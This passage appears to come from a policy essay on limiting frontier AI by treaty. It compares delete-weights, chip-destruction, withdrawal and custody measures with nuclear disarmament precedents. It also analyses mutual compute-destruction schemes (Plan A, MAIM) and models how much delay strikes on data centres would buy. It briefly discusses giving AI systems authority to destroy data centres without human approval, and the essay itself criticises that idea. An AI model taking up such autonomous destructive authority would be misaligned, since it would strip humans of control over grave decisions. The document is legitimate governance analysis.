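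Restricting experiments has a much larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They are also from the AI Futures Project, so this is not an independent check on the two-to-three-day figure, and the group's forecasts have changed a lot. Its *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The effect of the six-week delay depends on the same assumption. If each new model helped researchers by 50% instead of 10%, the four lost weeks in the example would set progress back by two weeks.

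## Measures that make dismantling hard to reverse

Anthropic's six-week delay changed little because the company kept its staff, chips, methods and older models, and could start the postponed run whenever it chose. A longer-lasting limit would have to remove some of these. Governments could eventually rebuild them, so the value of any dismantling step depends on how much time and money it would take to undo.

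### Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament

The members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adopted irreversibility as a principle in 2000 without agreeing on what it meant. In 2011 VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, proposed measuring it by the cost and difficulty of rearming. A background paper by Wilton Park (2023), a British government agency that hosts diplomatic conferences, justifies this approach on the grounds that it is hard to conceive of a state that could never rebuild its weapons.

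VERTIC's scale runs from a weak end, where a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components, to a strong end, where it gives up the weapons and all its means of making them. In New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford calls irreversibility in the strict sense "simply a fiction". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that a determined state could probably always rearm and asks only for disarmament that is adequately irreversible, so he and Ford disagree more about the word than the facts.

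*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) sets out steps that would make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse. A state could begin by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them under monitoring. It could then destroy the pits, the plutonium or uranium cores of the warheads, and close the workshops that make them. After that it could dispose of its weapons material and stop funding its weapons laboratories. The most drastic step is to close every plant, civilian or military, that could make weapons-grade uranium or separate plutonium. The steps that give the most confidence also cost the most and need the most intrusive inspection.

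The delay from any one step depends on what the state keeps. China made its first pit in one day, so destroying pits gains little time if the state still has the metal and the machine shop. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sold it for use in American power stations. Until a reactor burns such fuel, a state with enrichment plants could turn it back into weapons material with about a third of the work needed to start from natural uranium. Plutonium is harder to dispose of. The United States and Russia each agreed in 2000 to get rid of 34 tonnes, but Russia suspended the deal in 2016, and two years later the United States abandoned its half-built conversion plant after spending billions of dollars.

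Some dismantling steps look more final than they are. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of television cameras. It restarted the reactor in 2013 with a different cooling system.

Knowledge is the hardest part to remove. Perkovich and Acton (2008), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even if the nuclear states razed their weapons complexes and put all their nuclear material under inspection, the skills of their scientists, engineers and process workers would still let them build weapons sooner than anyone else. They therefore regard some hedging as inevitable, though in its mildest form rebuilding would take at least several months. They also expect opposition parties in democracies to attack any government that gave up the last weapons without keeping a way back, and they note that South Africa disarmed in secret.

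Perkovich and Acton think the problem would shrink. Governments could stop hiring weapons staff some years before dismantling the last warheads, keep only enough people to look after them safely, and then monitor what the former staff published. Since bomb-making depends partly on skills that people learn on the job, a former nuclear state would find the task as hard as any other country would once the last trained generation had died. The Wilton Park paper, by contrast, predicts that the necessary expertise will last for many generations. The physics and the drawings will probably survive, but the machinists' skills will not, so rebuilding would remain possible but become slower.

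Ritchie argues that the institutions of a weapons complex need constant funding, recruitment and political support, and start to decay when these stop. This decay would help much less with AI, because customers' payments would fund the upkeep of data centres.

### What each AI measure would add

The table gives rough delays for a state that loses one thing and keeps the rest. The delays build on the rebuilding times given earlier for data centres and training runs.

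| Measure | Added time to rebuild | What inspectors could confirm | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete weights | Up to about three months | Very little | Loss of the best models |
| Destroy chips, keep factories | Six months or more | Destruction of declared chips | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Destroy chips and close the supply chain | A decade or more | Most of it | Much of the advanced chip industry |
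| Restrict research | None at first, more each year | Large projects only | Scientific freedom |
| Disperse teams | Weeks at first, more after many years | Where known experts work | Surveillance of individuals |

**Weights.** A state that deleted its best model but kept its chips, data and records could train it again. In the earlier example, the training run took 58 days and post-training took 45. Deleting the curated data and the logs of past experiments as well might add another two months. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its servers, but they could not show that nobody had kept a copy. Deletion would therefore set an honest government back several months without delaying one that secretly kept the weights. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's cap and had already released the weights of many, which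 is why the draft does not ban the use of these models.

Destroying chips achieves little while factories can replace them. In 2025, chipmakers were selling about 100,000 H100-equivalents every three days. A government replacing its chips would still have to wait for delivery and installation, and would wait much longer if it had no access to the leading factories.

The MIRI draft counts a broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. It forbids states to destroy chips unsupervised and bars the resale of parts without permission. Otherwise a state could report chips as scrapped and move them to a hidden site. Destroying the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would eliminate hardware worth about $600 billion at that year's H100 price, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Customers would also lose the services that ran on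 the destroyed chips.

Governments could instead stop production and let the chips wear out. That would spare owners a sudden loss, but it could be slow. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year (an assumed rate), about 21 million of an initial 200 million would still work after ten years, and the stock would take about 27 years to fall below the 500,000 used in the earlier training example. Chips would probably fail faster as they aged, though those in storage would probably fail more slowly.

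**Factories.** The supply chain is the best target for inspectors because so few companies and plants are involved. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three plants probably make most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for inspecting such sites. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left.

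Closing the plants would also cut off chips for phones and ordinary computers. Governments could ban only AI chips, which inspectors can recognize by their large fast memory, but the plants could later return to making them. If governments ended only the production of new lithography machines, installed ones would keep working for years as long as somebody could service them. China also makes AI chips on older machines, so a ban limited to the newest machines would leave it with a supply.

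Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra decade is clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. Their draft would instead let the United States and China jointly cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Both would also have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, to stop a country from joining the treaty, building its own supply chain and then leaving.

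Limits on research add no delay at first, but they keep the existing delay from shrinking as methods improve. Methods can improve in jumps, and by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

The draft would ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and would let inspectors interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors who reviewed the code of permitted training runs might also find an undeclared method. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

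American law gives some precedent for keeping technical knowledge secret. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and since 1951 agencies have been able to forbid inventors to disclose their own patent applications. The United States also controlled the export of cryptography as if it were a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption software still spread around the world from 1991. Limits on publishing AI methods would have to begin early, because governments cannot withdraw a method that researchers have published.

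**Teams.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. Governments could track the careers of so few people, though this would intrude on their privacy. Paying all 5,000 a million dollars a year each to do unrelated work would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of the value of the chips.

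Dispersing staff would have only a weak effect at first, because a government in a crisis could call the same people back within weeks. The effect would grow slowly as their skills faded. Dispersal is a small enough burden to include in a treaty, but negotiators should not count on it for much warning.

### Rules for leaving

A treaty that removed all this could still fail if members were free to leave and rebuild. Most arms treaties allow withdrawal when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests, and differ mainly in how much notice they require. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months, the 1972 treaty on missile defences required six, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve. Under the 2017 treaty, a state that is fighting a war when its notice expires also remains bound until the war ends. This wartime rule addresses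 the crisis Schelling feared, but it is also the rule a government at war would be most tempted to ignore.

The MIRI draft also sets a twelve-month withdrawal period, and it requires a state that leaves to give up its AI infrastructure. Under inspection, the state would either move every large cluster and its chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the treaty's governing council, or make them permanently inoperable. It would also remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any precedent they could readily find. They fear that one departure would lead others to race, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, including switches that let each side shut down the other's chips, chips that need regular permission from several states to keep running, and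 keeping the infrastructure in third countries.

Forfeiture might work against a small state, but the council starts with only the United States and China as members and decides by consensus. The draft has no separate rule for when one of them leaves, so the departing state could block any arrangement for its own chips. Only its rival would then be in a position to enforce forfeiture, which would carry the dangers of attacking a nuclear power.

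Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the limit before the data centre was finished. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. Roughly seven out of ten of the 86 agreements in a sample Finke cites require longer notice than four months.

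The twelve-month period gives the remaining members time to disarm a state that leaves, and the four-month period lets members respond to an outsider. Finke's four-month figure depends on the outsider having to build a cluster. An outsider that already had a commercial cluster could convert it in days or weeks, and members who waited four months would be too late. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict the growth of computing power outside the treaty. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

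Notice also helps stability because, if a rival can start preparing the day a state announces its departure, neither gets the head start that a secret restart would give. But the departing state can use the notice period to prepare too. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934, and its designers drew the first plans for the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built, before the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. An AI treaty could specify which preparations a departing state may make during the notice period, such as hiring staff, and which must wait, such as clearing customers off its clusters.

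A fixed end date has a similar problem, as Finke notes. Developers who expected a treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing for its end, and interested parties would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The treaty's parties could add two years if they could not agree on those conditions. Companies could also time new data centres to open on the day the treaty ended, and governments would be unlikely to scrap factories that take a decade to replace for a five-year agreement.

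Perkovich and Acton considered a nuclear ban with no right of withdrawal. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons has no withdrawal clause, and a single departure from a nuclear ban would endanger every other state. But they doubted that governments would sign such a treaty and preferred strict conditions on leaving. A state found in violation could not withdraw. Any other state would first have to accept intrusive inspections to show that it had not started a secret programme. Equipment obtained through treaty cooperation would stay under inspection after withdrawal. An AI treaty could apply this last condition to chips bought while it was in force, which would be less demanding than requiring governments to hand them all over.

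### What the honest side gives up

All these measures slow down the honest party too. Their effect depends on whether a cheat starts from the same position as its rival or has kept something hidden. Suppose, as before, that the rival needs 20 days to notice a secret restart and five to decide how to respond.

| | Rebuilding takes 60 days | Rebuilding takes five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both start from nothing: time left to stop the cheat once the rival decides | 35 days | Almost five years |
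| Cheat reveals a finished system: time until the rival has its own | 65 days | Just over five years |

In the first row, deep dismantling helps a great deal, because governments would have years for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack on an unfinished factory, and a 25-day head start would hardly matter. In the second row, the same dismantling leaves the honest side unable to respond for five years. A cheat with a stock of hidden chips would fall somewhere between the two rows, and closer to the second the more it had done with the chips in secret.

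The honest side could still attack the cheat's data centre, but it would have to find the site first, and the cheat might have nuclear weapons. Keeping some ability to rebuild is therefore valuable early in a treaty, when inspectors know least about what the other side has hidden. Perkovich and Acton suggest that countries without nuclear weapons might accept nuclear states keeping the ability to rebuild for a limited period, as one more stage on the way to abolition. They urge the nuclear states to study together which rebuilding capabilities each could tolerate in the others.

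For AI, closing the supply chain before eliminating declared chips could reduce the advantage of hiding some. Suppose one side has 10 million declared chips and the other hides 100,000. If the honest side destroyed its chips at once, only the cheat would have any. Governments could instead close the supply chain first and let the declared chips wear out. If a fifth of the chips on each side failed each year, the honest side would have about 1.1 million left after ten years and the cheat about 11,000, still 1% as many. During those ten years, the honest side could respond to a breakout, and inspectors could look for the hidden site.

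Under that order, breakout time would still be short for years, because a million chips are plenty for a forbidden run. A cheating government could also store some of its chips unused so that they lasted longer. The order works best if factories close at the start, when both governments are probably least willing to close them, and it assumes that neither has a hidden factory. That is safer than assuming that neither has hidden chips, because a factory for advanced chips would be much harder to conceal than a data centre.

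## International custody and mutual control of dangerous facilities

If the chip factories closed first, both governments would still have enough compute for a forbidden run for years afterward. A treaty could reduce that danger by putting the most dangerous facilities outside any one government's control. American officials drew up the first detailed plan of this kind in 1946, for atomic energy. Several proposals for AI reuse parts of it, and some add the threat of destroying the facilities if a government breaks the agreement.

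### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam and power agency. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and he taught the others the physics. Their report appeared in March.

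The consultants rejected a treaty under which countries would ban nuclear weapons but run their own nuclear plants and accept inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would do its own research, even on explosives, to learn of new dangers early. Countries could still make medical isotopes, operate small research reactors and run power stations on fuel the authority had treated to make it hard to use in bombs. The report overestimated this treatment, which does little to keep plutonium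 out of weapons. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever the plant's stated purpose, so nobody would have to prove what the government intended.

The authority could not defend a plant against the country where it stood, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and the other countries would have similar plants to fall back on. In the earlier example, a state that rebuilt in secret finished 25 days ahead because its rival took 20 days to notice and five to decide. An open seizure would cut that lead to about five days if both sides had similar plants.

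The drawback was that the authority would build plants in countries that had none, bringing each host closer to a bomb. Schelling accepted much the same trade-off twenty years later when he called for equal readiness to rearm.

### What the Baruch plan changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but loosened its ownership of the mines. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working.

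Acheson thought the penalties were a mistake. If a great power seized its plants, a United Nations vote would hardly affect whether the others went to war. The demand for penalties also gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 31 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

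Each side's proposal required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the treaty had then collapsed, the Americans would also have had the experience of building them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

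Probably no version of the plan would have succeeded, because Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether international ownership would work, and no government has tried it on that scale since. It does suggest that leading and trailing states will disagree about who should give up what first.

### Hosting data centres abroad

An AI treaty could borrow part of the 1946 plan by moving data centres out of the countries that own them. The MIRI draft's withdrawal rule would require a government to ship its chips into custody abroad, or disable them, just when it had decided it needed them. Under permanent hosting, which the draft mentions as a stronger option, the government would give up its chips while relations were still good. To restart later, it would have to seize a site on foreign soil, which would be as clear a warning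 as seizing an Atomic Development Authority plant.

Governments have sent uranium abroad under similar arrangements. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. But depending on a foreign host is risky. In the 1970s Iran lent money to build Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, in return for a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution France delivered none of this uranium, and the two governments argued about the loan until 1991. A state that kept its chips abroad would depend on its host in the same way, which would make cheating harder but would also make governments reluctant to sign.

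Hosting would move the chips but not the engineers, and the owner could keep copies of the weights at home. It would therefore slow rebuilding only to the extent that the owner lacked another large stock of chips.

### A joint body for frontier compute

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is the proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority. An international organization would concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres. Only the organization could do AI research that used more than a set amount of compute, and that limit would fall as methods improved. States would run its models for approved purposes, on chips that it tracked.

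Its executive is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which was set up in the 1950s to put the heavy industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under common rules. The executive would have strong powers from the start, but a sufficiently large minority of member states could impose a pause in AI progress against its wishes.

If a state broke the rules, the organization could cut off that state's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Members would also have their own means of enforcement, in case one state gained control of the organization. About 30% of members, acting together, could switch off compute remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a site. The sites would be in remote places to limit casualties.

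The 30% rule would stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project, but a minority could also use it in an unrelated dispute. In a body of 50 members with one vote each, 15 could halt everyone's frontier AI. If votes were proportional to members' current shares of compute, the United States could do so alone.

The proposal departs from the 1946 plan by concentrating the facilities. If the organization had ten equal sites in ten countries, a government that seized one would have a tenth of the compute, and its rivals could still use the other nine. With only one site, the host could seize everything, and the other members would have to destroy it or let the host keep it. But a few sites are easier to guard and monitor than many. The 1946 consultants worried more about seizure, which would also be a serious risk for this proposal if the host were a great power.

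### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction rather than a joint owner. If the deal fails, this destruction is meant to return the two countries roughly to where they were before it.

In the simplest form of the arrangement Forethought describes, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A government that detected a breach would stop sending the messages and destroy the other country's data centres. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that putting the data centres in third countries would allow a government to destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk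 of starting a world war.

The host countries might object. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries that would bargain. A critic quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres when the reason for putting them there is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the right price would solve this.

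Power might be a bigger obstacle in Mongolia. The country's power stations can generate about two gigawatts, while American AI data centres may need about thirty by late 2027. Investors might also stay away. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement did not expect markets to be enthusiastic about data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing.

### Noticing a breach in time

The threat deters only if a government can detect a breach quickly and is able and willing to stop the chips quickly. Plan A's transparency rules would help with detection, since inspectors would have equipment inside every large data centre. Kokotajlo's team estimates that this equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it would take one to two years to develop.

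Speed matters because a collapse would be much faster with the compute that Plan A allows. Suppose a rival needs two days to notice a breach, three to decide and one to stop the chips. If the burst of progress would take a year, the cheat would be less than 2% of the way through after those six days. If it would take 15 days, the cheat would be 40% of the way through, and if it would take less than a day, the cheat would have finished before the rival noticed the breach.

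Forethought thinks reliably monitoring a determined government would be very difficult, and suggests that AI models everywhere should refuse to help anyone look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

A breach may also be hard to recognize. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles and each side knows that the other has radar. For AI, the signal might be a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that something dangerous has probably started. With a signal this unclear, a leader might suspect that the other side would use its switch for some other reason. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both sides' compute, and an American government that foresaw this would not sign the agreement.

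1a3orn also objects that Plan A describes how each side could destroy the other's compute but not how they would settle disputes before that point. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while in use. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the dispute ends with the two presidents bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

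An AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited 1a3orn to propose something better, and argued that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. The reply predates 1a3orn's point about signals and does not address it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team counts 1a3orn's and Forethought's criticisms among the constructive ones.

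The 1946 consultants partly answered the signal problem by defining a breach in terms of what a government did, not how dangerous it seemed. An AI treaty could do the same by listing acts such as expelling inspectors, sending troops to a data centre or starting a run above the agreed size without approval. Inspectors could report most of these without judging how capable a model had become. Such a list would not catch a dangerous method hidden inside an approved run, but it would cover the ways a government could openly restart.

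### Stopping the chips

Forethought worries that a few days' delay would also be too long for the destruction itself, since a cheating country might be ready to defend its sites with troops. It suggests barring each country from keeping forces near its own data centres or near the countries that host them.

The arrangement gets more complicated with a third power. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

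Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that pausing AI through a global compute shortage would concentrate power less than other ways of pausing it, because two to five governments could each cause a shortage, but none could spare itself and cut off only the countries it disliked.

Friedman argues that deliberate vulnerability may encourage governments to strike first, seize sites or destroy them in a false alarm. The danger of false alarms is real. The argument about striking first is weaker, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would gain little when the rival's weapons could still hit its own data centres in return. That could change if the AI in the destroyed data centres were running the rival's armed forces.

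### The will to act

Forethought is most concerned that a government able to destroy a cheating country's compute would choose not to. Fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage them from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. If China did nothing, both countries would keep their data centres, but China would enter the race behind the United States.

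Destroying data centres would not be enough. With its chip factories intact, the cheating side could soon replace what it had lost, and with billions of robots it could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the other side can destroy. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides. Companies might lobby against that, and Forethought notes that Nvidia alone got American export controls on its chips removed. If China were the side cheated on, it would also end up with a smaller share of the world's compute than it had under the deal.

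The more of its economy a government would lose by carrying out the threat, the surer it would have to be that it would otherwise lose the race. Suppose that an intact economy is worth 100 to the victim, an economy after mutual destruction is worth 40, and losing the race, whether to the rival or to an AI that nobody controls, is worth 0. The victim gets 40 for certain if it carries out the threat, and 100 if it does nothing and doesn't lose the race, so it should act only if it thinks the chance of losing is above 60%. If so much of the economy has moved into the zones that only 10 would be left, the chance has to be above 90%. The threat would therefore become less believable in the same years that a collapse would become faster.

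Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but it would make the problem of false alarms much worse, and it would give an enormous decision to AI in a treaty meant to keep AI under control.

The "continue" messages offer a milder remedy, because a government could withhold them for a few days without bombing anything. The chips would stop, inspectors could go in, and the chips could start again if the alarm proved false. If such a halt harmed both sides by only 1 on the same scale and reliably stopped a real breach, it would be worth ordering whenever the chance of losing was above 1%. With a threshold that low, governments might stop each other's chips often, sometimes as a bargaining tactic, and hospitals and banks would suffer each time. A treaty could give each side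 a limited number of days of stoppage a year and make any longer halt depend on what inspectors found. If a breach were proven, the victim would still face Forethought's choice.

### Threatened sabotage without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, relies on similar threats but needs no agreement. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start by quietly spoiling training runs and, as a last resort, launch missiles at data centres. The proposal's backers compare it with mutual assured destruction and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace.

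They also want governments to organize the threat by announcing in advance how they would escalate, keeping important AI sites vulnerable and perhaps giving rivals a share in an off-switch. MAIM would then be close to Plan A's arrangement, with espionage replacing much of the inspection.

Defenders argue that governments will sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is safer for them to prepare. If nobody could build superintelligence alone, states would have to develop AI on terms they at least tacitly shared, which would slow the race and keep one country or company from winning it.

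Critics doubt that the threat is credible. An attack on data centres in a nuclear-armed country risks massive retaliation, and no obvious event would show leaders when to strike. Sabotage also works best against a few large clusters. The Multi-Sovereign proposal, which builds on MAIM, warns that sabotage would become less effective if methods improved and training were spread over many sites. It adds that governments with equal AI would still compete to automate their economies and armies fastest, so sabotage would not end the race.

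Unlike a treaty, MAIM has no agreed line. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above the cap is a violation, and other states can say so publicly. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, using evidence from spies that it may be unable to show anyone. A state that attacked would also look more like an aggressor, because its target would have broken no promise. But MAIM does not require governments to sign anything. It would be more believable as a last resort behind a treaty than it is alone, because the treaty would supply the line and the inspectors.

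### How much delay strikes would buy

Both Plan A and MAIM assume that destroying compute would greatly delay a rival. One quantitative model tests this by projecting the compute available to the United States and China, removing some of it in simulated strikes, and calculating how much later each country reaches advanced AI.

The delays are shorter than the comparison with nuclear war suggests. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute in one attack causes little delay, because the industry is growing so fast that new chips soon replace those destroyed. Attacking the supply chain can delay a rival almost ten times as long, but mainly if it happens early. By the time there is clear evidence of dangerous models, most of the chips a rival needs are already installed. If both are attacked, the delay shrinks more slowly as the attack comes later. The most effective strategy in the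 model is to keep destroying 90% of new compute every month, which would amount to a long war.

The modeller's rough overall estimate is that an attack would delay superintelligence by one to five years. No simulated attack launched in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. A defender can recover much of the loss by taking over surviving chips. If the government gives nine-tenths of them to its leading company for research, it nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on compute and factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the leading company could end up with more research compute than it would have had in peacetime.

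The attacker would also have to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The modeller thinks this would be hard for the United States and nearly impossible for China, which has less reach overseas and would lose its own supply of imported chips if it attacked the factories. The modeller still thinks cyberattacks or sanctions might deter at lower risk, though nobody knows how well.

Some of the model's assumptions favour the defender. The country under attack keeps building at its planned pace, though investors might refuse to fund data centres that an enemy was bombing, in which case the government would have to. The model also covers only attacks on compute, so it leaves out the loss of staff or power supplies.

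The model describes a race, and deep limits would change its result. If a country's compute triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, it can replace a loss of 90% in about seven months. If a treaty allows only enough new chips to replace a fifth of the stock each year, replacing the same loss takes at least four and a half years. Enforcement by force would therefore achieve much more after governments had capped chip production than under Plan A, where production keeps growing. The delay would be this long only if the factories stayed capped, and a government that had just lost its data centres would have a strong reason to expand them.

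## When one side can rebuild faster than the other

A treaty can hold two countries to the same number of chips and still leave one much safer, because that one could return to the frontier faster. The faster country can wait for proof that its rival has restarted, but the slower one may not have time to.

### How unequal speed changes the game

Suppose the fast side needs 60 days to rebuild and the slow side 90. As before, each takes 20 days to notice a restart and five to decide how to respond.

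| Who starts | Fast side finishes | Slow side finishes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on the same day | Day 60 | Day 90 | Fast side 30 days ahead |
| Fast side first | Day 60 | Day 115 | Fast side 55 days ahead |
| Slow side first | Day 85 | Day 90 | Fast side 5 days ahead |
| Slow side first, hidden until it finishes | Day 155 | Day 90 | Slow side 65 days ahead |

Even if the slow side starts first, it finishes five days behind if its rival notices on day 20. To finish first, it has to stay hidden longer or slow the fast side down. Hiding until it finishes would gain the slow side 70 days, compared with 40 for the fast side, but it would have to keep the secret for longer. An attack that added 35 days to the fast side's rebuilding would turn the slow side's deficit into a 30-day lead.

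The earlier rebuilding game gave both governments the same payoffs. The payoffs below are invented to fit these times, and they assume that a slow side that restarts alone keeps its restart hidden.

| Outcome | Fast side's payoff | Slow side's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 10 | 10 |
| It restarts while its rival waits | 8 | 8 |
| Both restart | 6 | 3 |
| It waits while its rival restarts | 5 | 0 |

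By the earlier formula, the fast side should restart only if it thinks the chance of its rival restarting is above 2/3, and the slow side only if it thinks that chance is above 2/5. Both thresholds are higher than the 1/3 in the equal game, because the fast side loses less by being late and the slow side gains less from a race. Unequal speed alone therefore need not make a treaty more fragile.

Three changes to the payoffs matter more. If the slow side expects its rival to notice by day 20, restarting alone leads to a roughly level race, worth perhaps 4, and the slow side's threshold rises to 2/3. Good inspection therefore calms the slow side more than the fast side. If the slow side expects its position under the treaty to worsen every year, so that waiting is worth 8.5 instead of 10, its threshold falls to 1/7. If the fast side wants to dominate its rival and values a 55-day lead at 9.5,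 its threshold falls to 1/3 and it is no longer the more patient side.

### The naval treaties and Japan's forecast

The naval treaties between the world wars are a good test, because the United States could build ships far faster than Japan. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain keep 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70%, because they believed an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%.

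Britain and the United States partly made up the difference by agreeing not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also thought that Japan could not afford a building race with the United States. The treaty held back the United States, the faster builder, more than Japan, so Japan had good reason to keep it.

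For about a decade the naval treaties worked in Japan's favour, because Congress did not pay for all the ships they allowed, while Japan built close to its limits. But many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936. It could not build as fast as the United States, so it tried to get a head start in secret. It built the *Yamato* and a sister ship with 18-inch guns, larger than any American ship carried, and hid their size in the hope that the United States would take years to match them.

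In July 1940, after France fell, the US Congress authorized about 1.3 million tons of new warships, enough to enlarge the navy by roughly 70%. American steel output was more than ten times Japan's. The Japanese navy forecast that its strength would fall from about 70% of the American fleet in late 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff, told Japan's other leaders in July 1941 that the country had a chance of winning a war then, but that the chance would shrink with time. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

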